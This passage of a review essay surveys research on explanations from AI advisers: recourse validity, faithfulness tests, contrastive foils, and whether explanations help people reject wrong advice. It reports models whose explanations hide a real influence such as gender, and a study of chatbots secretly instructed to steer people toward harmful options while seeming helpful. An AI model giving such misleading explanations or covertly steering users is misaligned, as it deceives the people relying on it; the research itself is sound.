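Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. Let R₁, …, Rₖ be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough to cause a refusal, leaving out facts that define the request. An explanation that cites the changeable facts C is recourse-valid exactly when C shares at least one fact with every Rᵢ. In the housing case, R₁ is {assets} and R₂ is {home}, so an explanation that cites only assets is not recourse-valid.

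In this study, fixed rules determined each decision and the language model only explained it, so Arunkumar could calculate exactly which facts had caused each refusal. He used seven rule systems, four for access to software and three for American public benefits, and had 20 models explain 210 refusals that had more than one reason. He gave each model the rules and had it answer five times. The table shows some of the results.

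| Model | Named a rule that caused the refusal | Recourse-valid | Recourse-valid when asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 88% | 23% | 84% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92% | 40% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 99% | 99% |

Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters gave recourse-valid explanations 23% to 70% of the time, and the five commercial models did so 92% to 99% of the time. The rates fell as the number of reasons grew, averaging 12% for the smaller open models and 84% for the commercial ones when there were four or more reasons. Across all 20 models, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one reason in full would still have left the person refused.

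Checking whether an explanation's reasons are true is a poor way to tell whether acting on them would work. When Arunkumar asked three language models to judge whether the reasons were true, they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations. He then measured how often a judge would rate a recourse-valid explanation, meaning one that would work if acted on, above one that was not. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.62 when asked whether the reasons were correct and 0.97 when asked whether acting on them would work.

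Asking for every rule raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. Asking models to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference in the three small models tested. Letting models reason before answering raised the rate for four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%.

These rates are generous because an explanation counts as recourse-valid if any change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even a change it doesn't suggest. For the three small models, 25% to 34% of explanations were recourse-valid, but only 17% to 21% led to approval when Arunkumar applied exactly the changes proposed. In some refusals, the deciding fact was one the person couldn't change, such as citizenship, so no advice could work. Arunkumar didn't measure whether the models told people this.

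Hiding the rules lowered Gemma-4-31B's score from 97% to 58%, while the effect on the smaller open models ranged from a 19-point drop to a 29-point gain. An adviser that explains its own recommendation usually has no such rules to read.

### Leaving out a real influence or citing a false one

The housing explanation left out a fact that affected the decision. An explanation can also cite a fact that had no effect. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of explanation incomplete and the second unsound. One can find omissions by changing facts the explanation didn't mention, and false reasons by changing facts it did.

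For their main example in *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. They asked 100 times, then swapped the candidates' genders and asked again.

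| | Chose A | Chose B | Cited traits or skills | Cited age | Cited gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the man | 26% | 74% | 85% | 62% | 0% |
| A is the woman | 70% | 30% | 83% | 72% | 0% |

The swap cut B's share from 74% to 30%, far more than chance would explain. Gender therefore influenced the choice, although no explanation mentioned it. The stated reasons changed to fit the choice. One explanation favoured B because only her description included problem-solving, while another favoured A because of the experience that comes with age.

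B won 52% of the time on average across the two versions, so the candidates were about even apart from gender. Age and skills may still have been real reasons, since the effects of A's age and B's skills could have cancelled out. Testing this would require swapping the ages alone and then the skills alone.

Luo and colleagues deal with omissions by removing the unmentioned facts. Suppose GPT-3.5 chooses B and mentions only traits and skills:

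1. A helper model lists the facts in the question, here the candidates' ages, genders, and traits and skills.
2. It checks which of these the explanation cites, and finds only the traits and skills.
3. It rewrites the question without the ages and genders, which includes replacing "he" and "she".
4. The original model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the person sees only this answer and its explanation.

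Gender can't influence the second answer if the helper has removed every trace of it. But the method makes the answer fit the explanation, so the person never learns that gender influenced the first answer. Luo and colleagues intend the method for facts that shouldn't matter, such as gender in hiring, but it can also remove facts that should. If a medical adviser took kidney function into account but didn't mention it, the method would delete kidney function from the record and ask for a new recommendation.

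They first tested it on multiple-choice questions that included a hint from the user about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, the explanation rarely gave the hint as a reason (22.5% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B). The main measure was the correlation between how much each part of the question affected the answer and how often explanations cited that part. Removal raised this correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma.

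The second test used 100 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, and the gains were smaller and less certain. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B and from 0.73 to 0.80 for Qwen3.5-27B, but hardly changed for Qwen3.5-9B (0.78 to 0.79). The number of hidden influences dropped from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B but didn't drop for Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations cited different facts from one run to the next, so the helper removed different facts each time.

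Removal does not reduce false reasons, because every cited fact stays in the question whether or not it mattered. Luo and colleagues reduced them by also having the model split each question into parts and answer the parts in separate conversations. With both techniques, Qwen3.5-27B's false reasons fell from 25 to 12. Removal alone needs only query access, but each recommendation takes two answers from the adviser and extra work by the helper.

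### Evidence that self-explanations help

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that models' explanations of their own answers are imperfect but contain real information about how the models decide. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions based on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. A second model saw the answer and predicted how the first would answer for a similar record that differed in only one or two facts. It made one prediction without the first model's explanation and one with it.

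They measured the improvement as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6/20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of records, the gains ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model, and accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Any sensible explanation might help with prediction, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of gain. Explanations by other models produced 88% to 95% as much gain as the models' own. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on any special information a model has about itself, but the small remainder is more direct evidence that the explanations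 are faithful.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. As in the nurse example, the explanation left out gender.

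These results are compatible with Rastogi's, because a whole explanation can improve predictions on average even if many of its individual reasons have little effect. In the terms used earlier, Mayne and colleagues measured something closer to fidelity than to faithfulness, although comparing records that differ in only one or two facts makes it harder to predict well from a false reason. The gain varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Every question had only two possible answers, so the study doesn't show how well models explain choosing one option over another when there are many. The study also used language models, not people, to make the predictions.

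### Whether editing the input is a fair test

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that self-explanations are faithful, but they also think that the usual tests suit them poorly. Many of these tests remove or change part of the input and check whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons why this can mislead:

- A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a change after an edit may be ordinary variation.
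- Small changes in wording can also alter the answer, even the removal of a comma.
- A model may answer from what it learned in training, so removing a fact from the input may have no effect. Facts can also work in combination, which a test of one fact at a time can miss.

Their opinion paper reports no new experiment, but the other studies show how serious these problems are. Variation between runs is the easiest to handle. Rastogi set his models to pick the most likely next word every time, and they repeated their original choice in all 1,264 cases. Advisers in everyday use often pick words partly at random, so his results may not describe them exactly. Matton and colleagues instead asked each version of the nurse question many times.

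Mayne and colleagues estimated that, because Qwen3-32B sometimes changes its answers, even a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. This variation therefore explains some, but less than half, of the shortfall from 100%.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to rule out. Rastogi's irrelevant sentences changed some choices, which supports the objection. His attempt to control for this was imperfect because the two sentences differed in style. Mayne and colleagues avoided artificial edits by comparing real records, but this requires a large collection of similar cases. The third problem remains for anyone who tests one reason at a time, as the housing example shows. The objections are a good reason to distrust the result of a single edit without repeats or controls, but they don't rule out careful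 tests.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather treat self-explanations as arguments for a person to assess. A doctor who reads that Q requires normal kidneys can check this against the patient's chart and a drug guide, whatever led the adviser to recommend P. This approach is sensible, though a fluent argument can also persuade people to accept wrong advice. It doesn't replace testing, since Herrewijnen and colleagues say that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

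### Comparing two words inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for a contrast without relying on the model's own account. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) does this for single words. GPT-2, an early language model, completed "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary feature attribution tends to assign the most importance to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but not why the verb is "barking".

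Yin and Neubig instead measured how each input word affected the score for "barking" minus the score for a foil. The word "dog" stood out when the foil was "crying", and "stop" stood out when it was "walking". The influence of "from" mostly cancels because it supports all three verbs. Contrastive scores were better than non-contrastive ones at picking out the words that determine which output is grammatical, and they helped people predict which of two words the model would produce. Two of the method's three versions need access to the model's internals, while the third deletes words one at a time and needs only the scores for the two outputs.

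Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the idea to mistakes on standard tests of instruction-following, maths, coding and multi-step tasks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token (a word or part of a word) and a replacement that would have corrected the answer. They found a suitable pair for only 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the test. In one of these mistakes, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma although the user had forbidden them. The word "commas" in the instruction did not lower the score for a comma, whereas in a larger model it clearly did.

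In most of the suitable cases outside maths, the scores for the input words were enough to suggest what had gone wrong. Many of the maths mistakes remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the influences through the model's layers. On average, hiding about two of the most influential input tokens turned the model away from its wrong output, which is some evidence that the scores were faithful.

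Advice usually takes many words, so the recommendation and the foil may not diverge at a single token. An adviser could give just the letter of its chosen option, but its letter and its prose may respond differently to changes. Rastogi also recorded the probability his models gave each option's letter. In four of his twelve comparisons, these probabilities and the written choices pointed in opposite directions.

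## An exercise adviser that predicts what the user would choose

A contrastive explanation can fail if the software picks a foil the person never had in mind. For example, one drone's explanation compared flying to a charging station with charging before it got there. Buçinca and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by predicting what people would choose and using that prediction as the foil.

The adviser recommends exercise for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The user has to pick the best of seven exercises for her. The user reads that many people would choose resistance training but the AI suggests pilates. The explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. A unilateral explanation of the same advice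 lists everything in favour of pilates: it is gentle enough for Natalie, it suits both her goals, and people usually do it indoors and in groups.

### Two sets of weights

Like the route planner described earlier, the system adds up weighted scores, here for seven kinds of match between the person and the exercise. Two penalise an exercise for being too hard or too easy, three cover goals (cardiovascular fitness, muscle and flexibility), and two cover preferences (indoors or outdoors, alone or in a group).

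One set of weights represents an expert and the other represents laypeople. The system learned both in the same way:

1. Collect choices. An expert in human movement sorted exercises for 12 fictional people, which gave 322 comparisons between pairs of exercises. For the lay weights, 20 online workers made five choices each without AI help. Choosing one exercise out of seven means preferring it to six others, so these 100 choices gave 600 comparisons.
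2. For each pair, subtract one exercise's match scores from the other's.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict from these differences which exercise the person preferred. Its coefficients are the weights.

When the adviser is right, it recommends the exercise with the highest score under the expert's weights. The foil is whichever other exercise scores highest under the lay weights. As with the two routes, the system then subtracts the foil's weighted scores from those of the recommended exercise, using the expert's weights for both. The explanation presents the positive differences as reasons for the recommendation and the negative ones as advantages of the foil.

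The made-up numbers below show how this could work for Natalie.

| | Match: pilates | Match: resistance training | Difference, expert's weights | Difference, lay weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | 1 | −1 | 2 × 2 = +4 | 1 × 2 = +2 |
| Muscle | −0.5 | 1 | 2 × −1.5 = −3 | 3 × −1.5 = −4.5 |
| Total | | | +1 | −2.5 |

The expert's weights favour pilates and the lay weights favour resistance training. GPT-4 turns the expert's column into prose. It says that resistance training is better for muscle but gives flexibility as the reason for pilates, and it adds a fact that links pilates to flexibility, such as that pilates lengthens the muscles. One of the researchers checked the explanations by hand and found that GPT-4 sometimes mixed up indoor and outdoor preferences but made no other major errors. The method requires the adviser's weights. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how long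 an explanation takes to generate.

The title of their paper promises explanations that anticipate misconceptions, but the system doesn't identify the misconception. In the table, both sets of weights count flexibility in favour of pilates. They differ in how much importance they give to muscle, which the explanation doesn't mention. The lay weights also rest on the assumption that people know what each exercise does. Someone who wrongly thinks that pilates has no effect on flexibility would look like someone who doesn't care about flexibility.

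### How well it predicted people

Given two exercises, the lay weights predicted which one a person would prefer 69% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The expert's weights reached 86% for the expert. People disagreed a good deal about many of the fictional characters, so no single model could have predicted all of them well. (The paper describes 30 rounds of testing, each leaving out one participant, but there were only 20 participants and 30 characters. The 69% may therefore describe new characters, not new people.)

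Accuracy on pairs of exercises doesn't show how often the predicted favourite is the one a person would pick out of seven. Buçinca and colleagues don't report that rate, although they had the data to calculate it, because one group in their experiment chose an exercise before seeing any advice.

The lay model's top choice also matched the expert model's for 60% of 50 new characters, while individuals chose correctly only about 30% of the time. Averaging many people's choices probably cancelled out some of their mistakes. Whenever the two models agree, the lay model's top choice is the recommended exercise, so the system uses the lay model's second choice as the foil. The user is then told that "many people" would choose an exercise that the model predicts would be only the second most popular.

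### The experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 American adults online and kept 628 after excluding those who seemed inattentive or confused. Each person made five choices alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. The adviser was right in 10 of the 14 tasks. The researchers measured skill by the score on the last five tasks, adjusted for the score on the first five.

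| Condition | Correct afterwards, without AI | Effect size against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 0.30 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 0.40 |
| Contrastive, person's own first choice as foil | 43% | 0.47 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 0.65 |

The effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores within them. All three contrastive groups did significantly better than the group without AI, but the unilateral group did not.

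The main result is the difference between predicted foils and unilateral explanations, 47% against 39% (p = 0.02), or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. The effect size was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). The test came straight after the practice, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasts.

Contrastive explanations with predicted foils didn't significantly reduce accuracy compared with unilateral explanations while people had the adviser's help. People chose correctly 56% of the time with predicted foils, 58% with unilateral explanations and 31% without AI. The confidence interval still allows for a small loss. Accepting every recommendation would have given 71% accuracy, and people in both explanation groups followed wrong advice about equally often.

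The researchers excluded people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI, which may exaggerate the gains over the group without it. The comparison between predicted foils and unilateral explanations doesn't have this problem. In the four tasks where the simulated adviser was wrong, its recommendations came from the lay weights but its reasons came from the expert's weights. Those explanations were therefore unfaithful, because the expert's weights would have led to a different exercise.

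Predicted foils helped people more if they scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. High scorers got 52% right afterwards if they had seen predicted foils and 40% if they had seen unilateral explanations. For low scorers, the figures were 42% and 38%. People's sense of their own competence was unrelated to how much they had learned, so developers couldn't measure this kind of benefit by asking users about it.

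### When the prediction is wrong

People who saw predicted foils never said what they would have chosen, so right predictions can't be compared with wrong ones. The closest available comparison is with the group that saw random foils, for whom the software picked one of the six other exercises at random and presented it as many people's choice. This group learned less than the group with predicted foils, 41% against 47%, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

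Even a random foil will match the predicted one about a sixth of the time, and Buçinca and colleagues point out that most of the seven exercises would give most of the characters some benefit. They expect a random foil to do worse in medicine, where the doctor would waste effort on a treatment obviously useless for the patient.

For the group that chose first, the foil was always the user's actual choice, yet this group learned no more than the group with predicted foils (43% against 47%, not a significant difference). This is some evidence against the idea that people learn more because the foil matches their own thinking. The result may be partly an artefact, because anyone in this group whose first choice agreed with the adviser got a unilateral explanation. Some of the benefit may also come from having to consider two options, whichever options they are.

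A wrong foil can also influence the choice. Among people who rejected the recommendation, those who had been shown a foil were much more likely to pick it than those in the unilateral group were to pick the same exercise. They picked random foils about as often as predicted ones. A doctor who had never considered treatment R might therefore start to consider it because the adviser wrongly guessed that she already had. The words "many people would choose" may have caused part of this effect, since they accompanied every foil shown before a decision.

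### Asking, ranking or predicting

| Source of the foil | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person names it | A moment of the person's time | The person may have no alternative in mind, or dislike having to choose first |
| The adviser's second choice | The adviser's ranking | The person may never have considered it |
| A prediction of the person's choice | Records of choices that people made without the adviser | The prediction may be wrong |

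Asking the user gives the most reliable foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* notes that a person who names a foil also points to the part of the system they don't understand. But in the exercise study, people who had to choose first felt less competent, less free and less connected to the AI than people who saw a predicted foil. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an adviser who criticises each decision comes across as a micromanager. A user who asks "why not Q?" because she wants to know may not feel this way.

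The adviser's second choice is the easiest foil to obtain. It matched the predicted foil in 62.7% of 1,000 simulated cases, so for this task the data on human choices changed the foil a little over a third of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the adviser's second choice, so nobody knows whether those changes accounted for any of the learning.

An adviser could predict the user's choice without a model of the average person. Where professional guidelines exist, it could use the guideline's recommendation as the foil, since a doctor is likely to have that in mind. It could also use a model trained on one doctor's past decisions, though that model would need updating as she learned from the adviser.

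These sources can be combined. One of the ship's officers interviewed by Jose and colleagues suggested that the system propose a first alternative and let the officer replace it. This seems the best arrangement when there is time, because it gives a reasonable foil to people who have none in mind and lets everyone else correct the guess.

### What people mean by "why"

If the adviser does have to guess, it can follow how people guess. The bank robber Willie Sutton reportedly said that he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". Besch and Gerstenberg use this as an example of an answer to the wrong question. The person asking wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

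The experiment used 15 short scenes. In one, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. The person could be asking why Sally opened it and not Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. One group of about 50 people chose what they thought the questioner meant. Three other groups of about the same size judged the alternatives in different ways, and the table shows how closely each judgement matched the first group's choices.

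| Judgement | Correlation with the chosen foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next, before the event | 0.58 |
| What is closest to what happened | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead, after the event | 0.82 |

The last judgement was the best predictor because the event itself is informative. Once Sally has opened the window, we know she wanted to do something about the heat, so the air conditioning becomes a more natural alternative.

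The same may be true of advice. Buçinca and colleagues' model predicts what people would choose before they see a recommendation. Someone who reads "pilates" may start to wonder about another gentle exercise, such as swimming, even if she would have chosen resistance training on her own. A better model might predict the foil from the recommendation as well as from the case. This is an extrapolation, since the scenes were about other people's actions, not advice. The study that used those scenes also had no real questioner, so it measured whether people agreed about the foil, not whether they were right.

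Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same scenes to four language models, 50 times each. Llama-3.1-70B gave the most common human answer in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, the number expected from guessing. The models' judgements of what could have happened instead also predicted their choice of foil much less well than people's judgements predicted theirs. The models had to reply with a single letter, and newer models that reason before answering may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a person who asks a chatbot "why P?" should state the alternative, as the researchers advise.

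### Second choices in bad weather

In *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025) tried a more demanding way of asking. Their system learns how one person decides and alerts them when a choice departs from their usual pattern. The 44 participants were students and staff at a Canadian university, not pilots. They had to choose how an aircraft should respond to a storm in its path. They could stay on course, go round the storm on either side or fly over it, and they decided for themselves how to weigh fuel against distance from the storm.

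1. Each person made 130 ordinary choices.
2. In 20 further cases, they picked the best option and the second best, then changed one factor, such as fuel consumption, until the second best became the better one.
3. For half the participants, the system learned only from the 130 ordinary choices. For the other half, the 20 edited cases replaced the last 20 ordinary ones.
4. The system then predicted each person's choices in 20 new cases.

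Step 2 gives the explainer a foil and the person's own counterfactual for it. On average, learning from these edited cases did not help the system predict people's choices, although in principle they show where a person's preference switches. The system predicted 71.8% of choices after learning from ordinary cases and 58.9% after learning from edited ones. When Ramon Alaman and colleagues retrained the system both ways for every participant, the gap shrank to 3.9 percentage points (67.5% against 63.6%) and was not significant (p = 0.06).

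The edited cases seemed to help more when people made small changes and to do more harm when they made large ones (a correlation of −0.34). A large change takes the case well past the point where the preference switches, so it reveals little about where that point is. People who made small edits may also have been more careful or consistent in general, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of edit size.

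People can therefore name a second choice, but many can't say accurately what would make it their first choice. With 130 ordinary decisions from each person, the study's personal models predicted roughly seven in ten choices among four options. Few advisers could collect that many decisions from a user before giving any advice, although a hospital might already have them in its records.

### Winning against a weak foil

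An adviser that chooses its own foil can make bad advice look good without saying anything false. The argument goes as follows:

1. A contrastive explanation shows that the recommended option beats one alternative.
2. Every option except the worst beats at least one alternative.
3. An adviser that picks the foil can therefore nearly always give a true explanation in which its recommendation wins.
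4. Someone who takes that win as a sign that the recommendation is good will sometimes accept a bad one.

With seven exercises to choose from, the adviser could recommend the sixth best and truthfully explain why it is better than the seventh. The adviser can also praise a poor option in a unilateral explanation, but that doesn't suggest the option has passed a test.

This needn't be deliberate. In the four tasks where the exercise adviser was wrong, the foil was also wrong, and Buçinca and colleagues say it was an even worse choice. They suspect that people compared two poor options and settled for the better one, which may be why seeing a second option didn't make them more sceptical. They didn't test foils that were better than the advice. Besch and Gerstenberg raise the related possibility that explainers prefer foils for which they have a good answer.

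Research on shopping and search describes a similar effect. People choosing between two options can change their preference when a third is added that is clearly worse than one of them. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated an irrelevant document as more relevant when a distinctly worse one appeared beside it.

An adviser may also have a reason to do this on purpose, for example if its owner earns a commission. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with a chatbot. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and some of the chatbots had secret instructions to promote a harmful one. In decisions about personal problems, people moved to a harmful option in 42% of cases with a manipulative chatbot and 13% with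 a neutral one. Yet 86% of those with the manipulative chatbot found it helpful, compared with 87% of those with the neutral one. The manipulative chatbots could use any argument, so the study doesn't show how much a weak foil could achieve alone. But because people found both kinds of chatbot about equally helpful, users' approval would be a poor way to detect a weak foil.

One reply to the argument is that a person who already has a better option in mind will notice that the explanation doesn't mention it. But that protects experts more than beginners, who most need the advice. Another reply is that a weak foil may backfire, since showing people a foil makes some of them choose it. But a seller promoting one product may gain more from the comparison than it loses to the foil.

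Drug companies face the same temptation when they choose what to test a new drug against. *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* cites research finding that 16 of the 97 cancer drug approvals in the United States between 2013 and 2018 relied on trials with a substandard comparison treatment, meaning one that guidelines didn't recommend or that earlier evidence had shown to be less effective than another. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* concludes that two prostate cancer trials, which used a placebo although modestly effective drugs existed, probably overestimated the survival benefit.

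Some of the remedies used in medicine could be adapted for AI advisers. The Declaration of Helsinki, a set of ethical principles for medical research, requires new treatments to be compared with the best proven treatment where there is one. Under an equivalent rule, an adviser would use its second choice as the foil unless the user named another. This would stop the adviser from choosing a weak foil, but it relies on the adviser's ranking. If the scores favour whatever earns the most commission, the second choice will be suspect as well.

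*Requirements for benefit assessment in Germany and England* explains that in Germany, a public body decides which comparison treatments are acceptable for assessing a new drug's benefit, and the manufacturer chooses one of them. A hospital could similarly require its adviser to compare every recommendation with the treatment in the current guideline. This would work even if the adviser's own ranking were wrong, provided the guideline is good.

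Users can protect themselves if the adviser lets them replace the foil. For an adviser that adds up weighted scores, comparing the recommendation with all six other exercises takes almost no extra computing time, so the screen could also show where the foil ranks. Developers who say their adviser predicts the user's choice should have to prove it, which they could do by asking a sample of users to choose first and publishing how often the predicted foil matched. None of these studies tested whether such measures help people spot bad advice.

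## Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

An adviser that leaves the final decision to a person depends on that person to catch its mistakes. Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow an adviser that is wrong, and under-reliance when they ignore one that is right. A good explanation would reduce both, but many studies measure something else. Four outcomes are easy to confuse:

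- Liking: how satisfied people are with the explanation.
- Trust: how far they say they would rely on the adviser.
- Correct decisions: how often they end up with the right answer, whether or not the adviser had it.
- Error detection: how often they reject the adviser's answer when it is wrong.

People can like an explanation, or trust the adviser more because of it, without making better decisions. Winikoff's contrastive explanations raised trust, but only in systems that were acting sensibly. The exercise adviser's predicted foils improved people's skill, but people followed its wrong advice about equally often with or without a foil.

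Correct decisions and error detection can also move in opposite directions. If the adviser is right a share p of the time, people accept a share a of its right answers, and they replace a share r of its wrong answers with the right one, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate overall while making them worse at rejecting wrong advice. Suppose the adviser is right 60% of the time, and people accept 75% of its right answers and correct 40% of its wrong ones. They then decide correctly 61% of the time. If a persuasive explanation makes them accept 95% of the right answers but correct only 20% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 65%, although people now correct half as many mistakes.

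### Visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured both outcomes. In their main experiment, 100 people each solved ten puzzles in which they had to work out the pattern in a set of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options. One group of 20 had no help. The other four groups, also of 20, saw an AI's answer, which was right for six of the ten puzzles. One of these groups saw only the answer, and the other three also got one of the following:

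- an explanation in fluent English, written by a language model
- a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most affected the AI's answer
- the AI's probability for each of the eight options

People solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and 53.5% to 60.5% with the AI, depending on the kind of support. The four groups with AI did not differ significantly from one another, so the explanation, the heatmap and the probabilities had no measurable benefit over the AI's answer alone.

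The table shows how two of the groups responded to right and wrong answers. The 57.0% follows from the other two figures in its row. The last row is for a simple rule, described below, that nobody used during the experiment.

| | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
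| Rule based on the probabilities | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |

The gap between 16.2% and 37.5% is the difference between 13 and 30 corrected answers out of 80. A test across all four groups with AI gave p = .055, just short of significance. Comparing only the highest and lowest of the four after seeing the results would overstate the evidence.

The groups also had different AI models and different puzzles. The explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network that picks answers to such puzzles. Cohen and colleagues gave the groups different puzzles so that each model would be right six times out of ten. Claude's mistakes may have been more tempting than DCNet's, or the puzzles in its group may have been harder.

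The measure required people both to notice an error and to find the right answer, so someone who rejected the AI's answer but chose another wrong one counted as having failed. Since people working alone solved only a quarter of the puzzles, some may have suspected a mistake that they couldn't fix. A doctor who suspects an error could order a test or ask a colleague, so noticing one is useful even without knowing the right answer.

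An earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim, describing a "persuasion paradox" in which fluent explanations increase people's confidence and reliance without improving their joint performance with the AI, and sometimes harm it. The November 2026 version makes a softer claim that fits the data better. It reports that the differences in correcting errors were not statistically significant, and that no single kind of support works best for every task.

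The evidence that explanations raise people's confidence is firmer. In a separate experiment, 27 people answered similar puzzles three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation or heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and stayed about the same with the explanation (48.8%). Confidence on a five-point scale hardly changed with the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation (p = .010).

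These people also under-relied on the AI. The researchers had told them it was right about 76% of the time. If that rate held for these puzzles, people would have done much better by accepting every answer it gave.

### Handing over the easy cases

The rule in the table's last row uses the AI's answer if the AI's two highest probabilities differ by more than 10 percentage points, and the person's answer otherwise. Cohen and colleagues set this threshold before they looked at people's performance, then applied the rule to the answers of the 20 people who had seen the probabilities.

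Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The rule would have restored 23 right answers that people had rejected and undone 5 corrections that they had made. That is a good trade if all mistakes are equally serious, but not if the five lost corrections are the dangerous cases.

The result comes from only ten puzzles, so a different ten could easily give a different balance. The rule also works only if the AI's probabilities are lower when it is likely to be wrong. DCNet's probabilities often were, according to the earlier version of the paper, but ChatGPT-5 tended to give its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not that answer was right.

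### Questions in words

Cohen and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, an entrance test for American law schools. Eighty people in four groups answered ten questions each, with four options per question. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and again six of the ten were right.

| | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
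| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

This time the language model's explanations did best on every measure. They led to significantly more correct decisions than any other kind of support, and only the people who received them did better than the AI alone, which would have scored 60%. Even so, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

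The error-correction result warrants some caution. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction (H = 22.30), which may be a copying slip. The study also had no group without AI, so its results don't show how many of these questions people could have answered on their own.

Explanations helped here but not with the puzzles. The earlier version of the paper suggests this is because explanations in words suit questions in words, whereas a reader has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. Another possible reason, which matters more for contrastive explanations, is that the researchers asked the language model to give reasons only for its best answer to each puzzle, but to comment on all four options for each LSAT question in a sentence or two each. When ChatGPT-5 chose a wrong LSAT answer, the reader could therefore still see what it had written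 about the right one.

Comments on all four answers might be why people caught more of the model's mistakes, but we can't tell from this experiment because the task, the model and the number of options also changed. A test would need two groups with the same questions and the same model, one seeing comments on only the chosen answer and the other seeing comments on all four.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups in either experiment. On the LSAT questions, people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations rated their trust at 4.45 out of 5 on average, even though 40% of the answers were wrong.

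### How much an explanation could help

An explanation can fail because it contains nothing useful, because the person already knew what it contained, or because the person didn't use it. Decision theory offers a way to tell these apart. Let R(V) be the best average score that anyone could achieve after seeing the information V, if they knew exactly how V relates to the right answer. Three quantities then matter:

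1. The most that any information about the case could add: R(case) − R(nothing).
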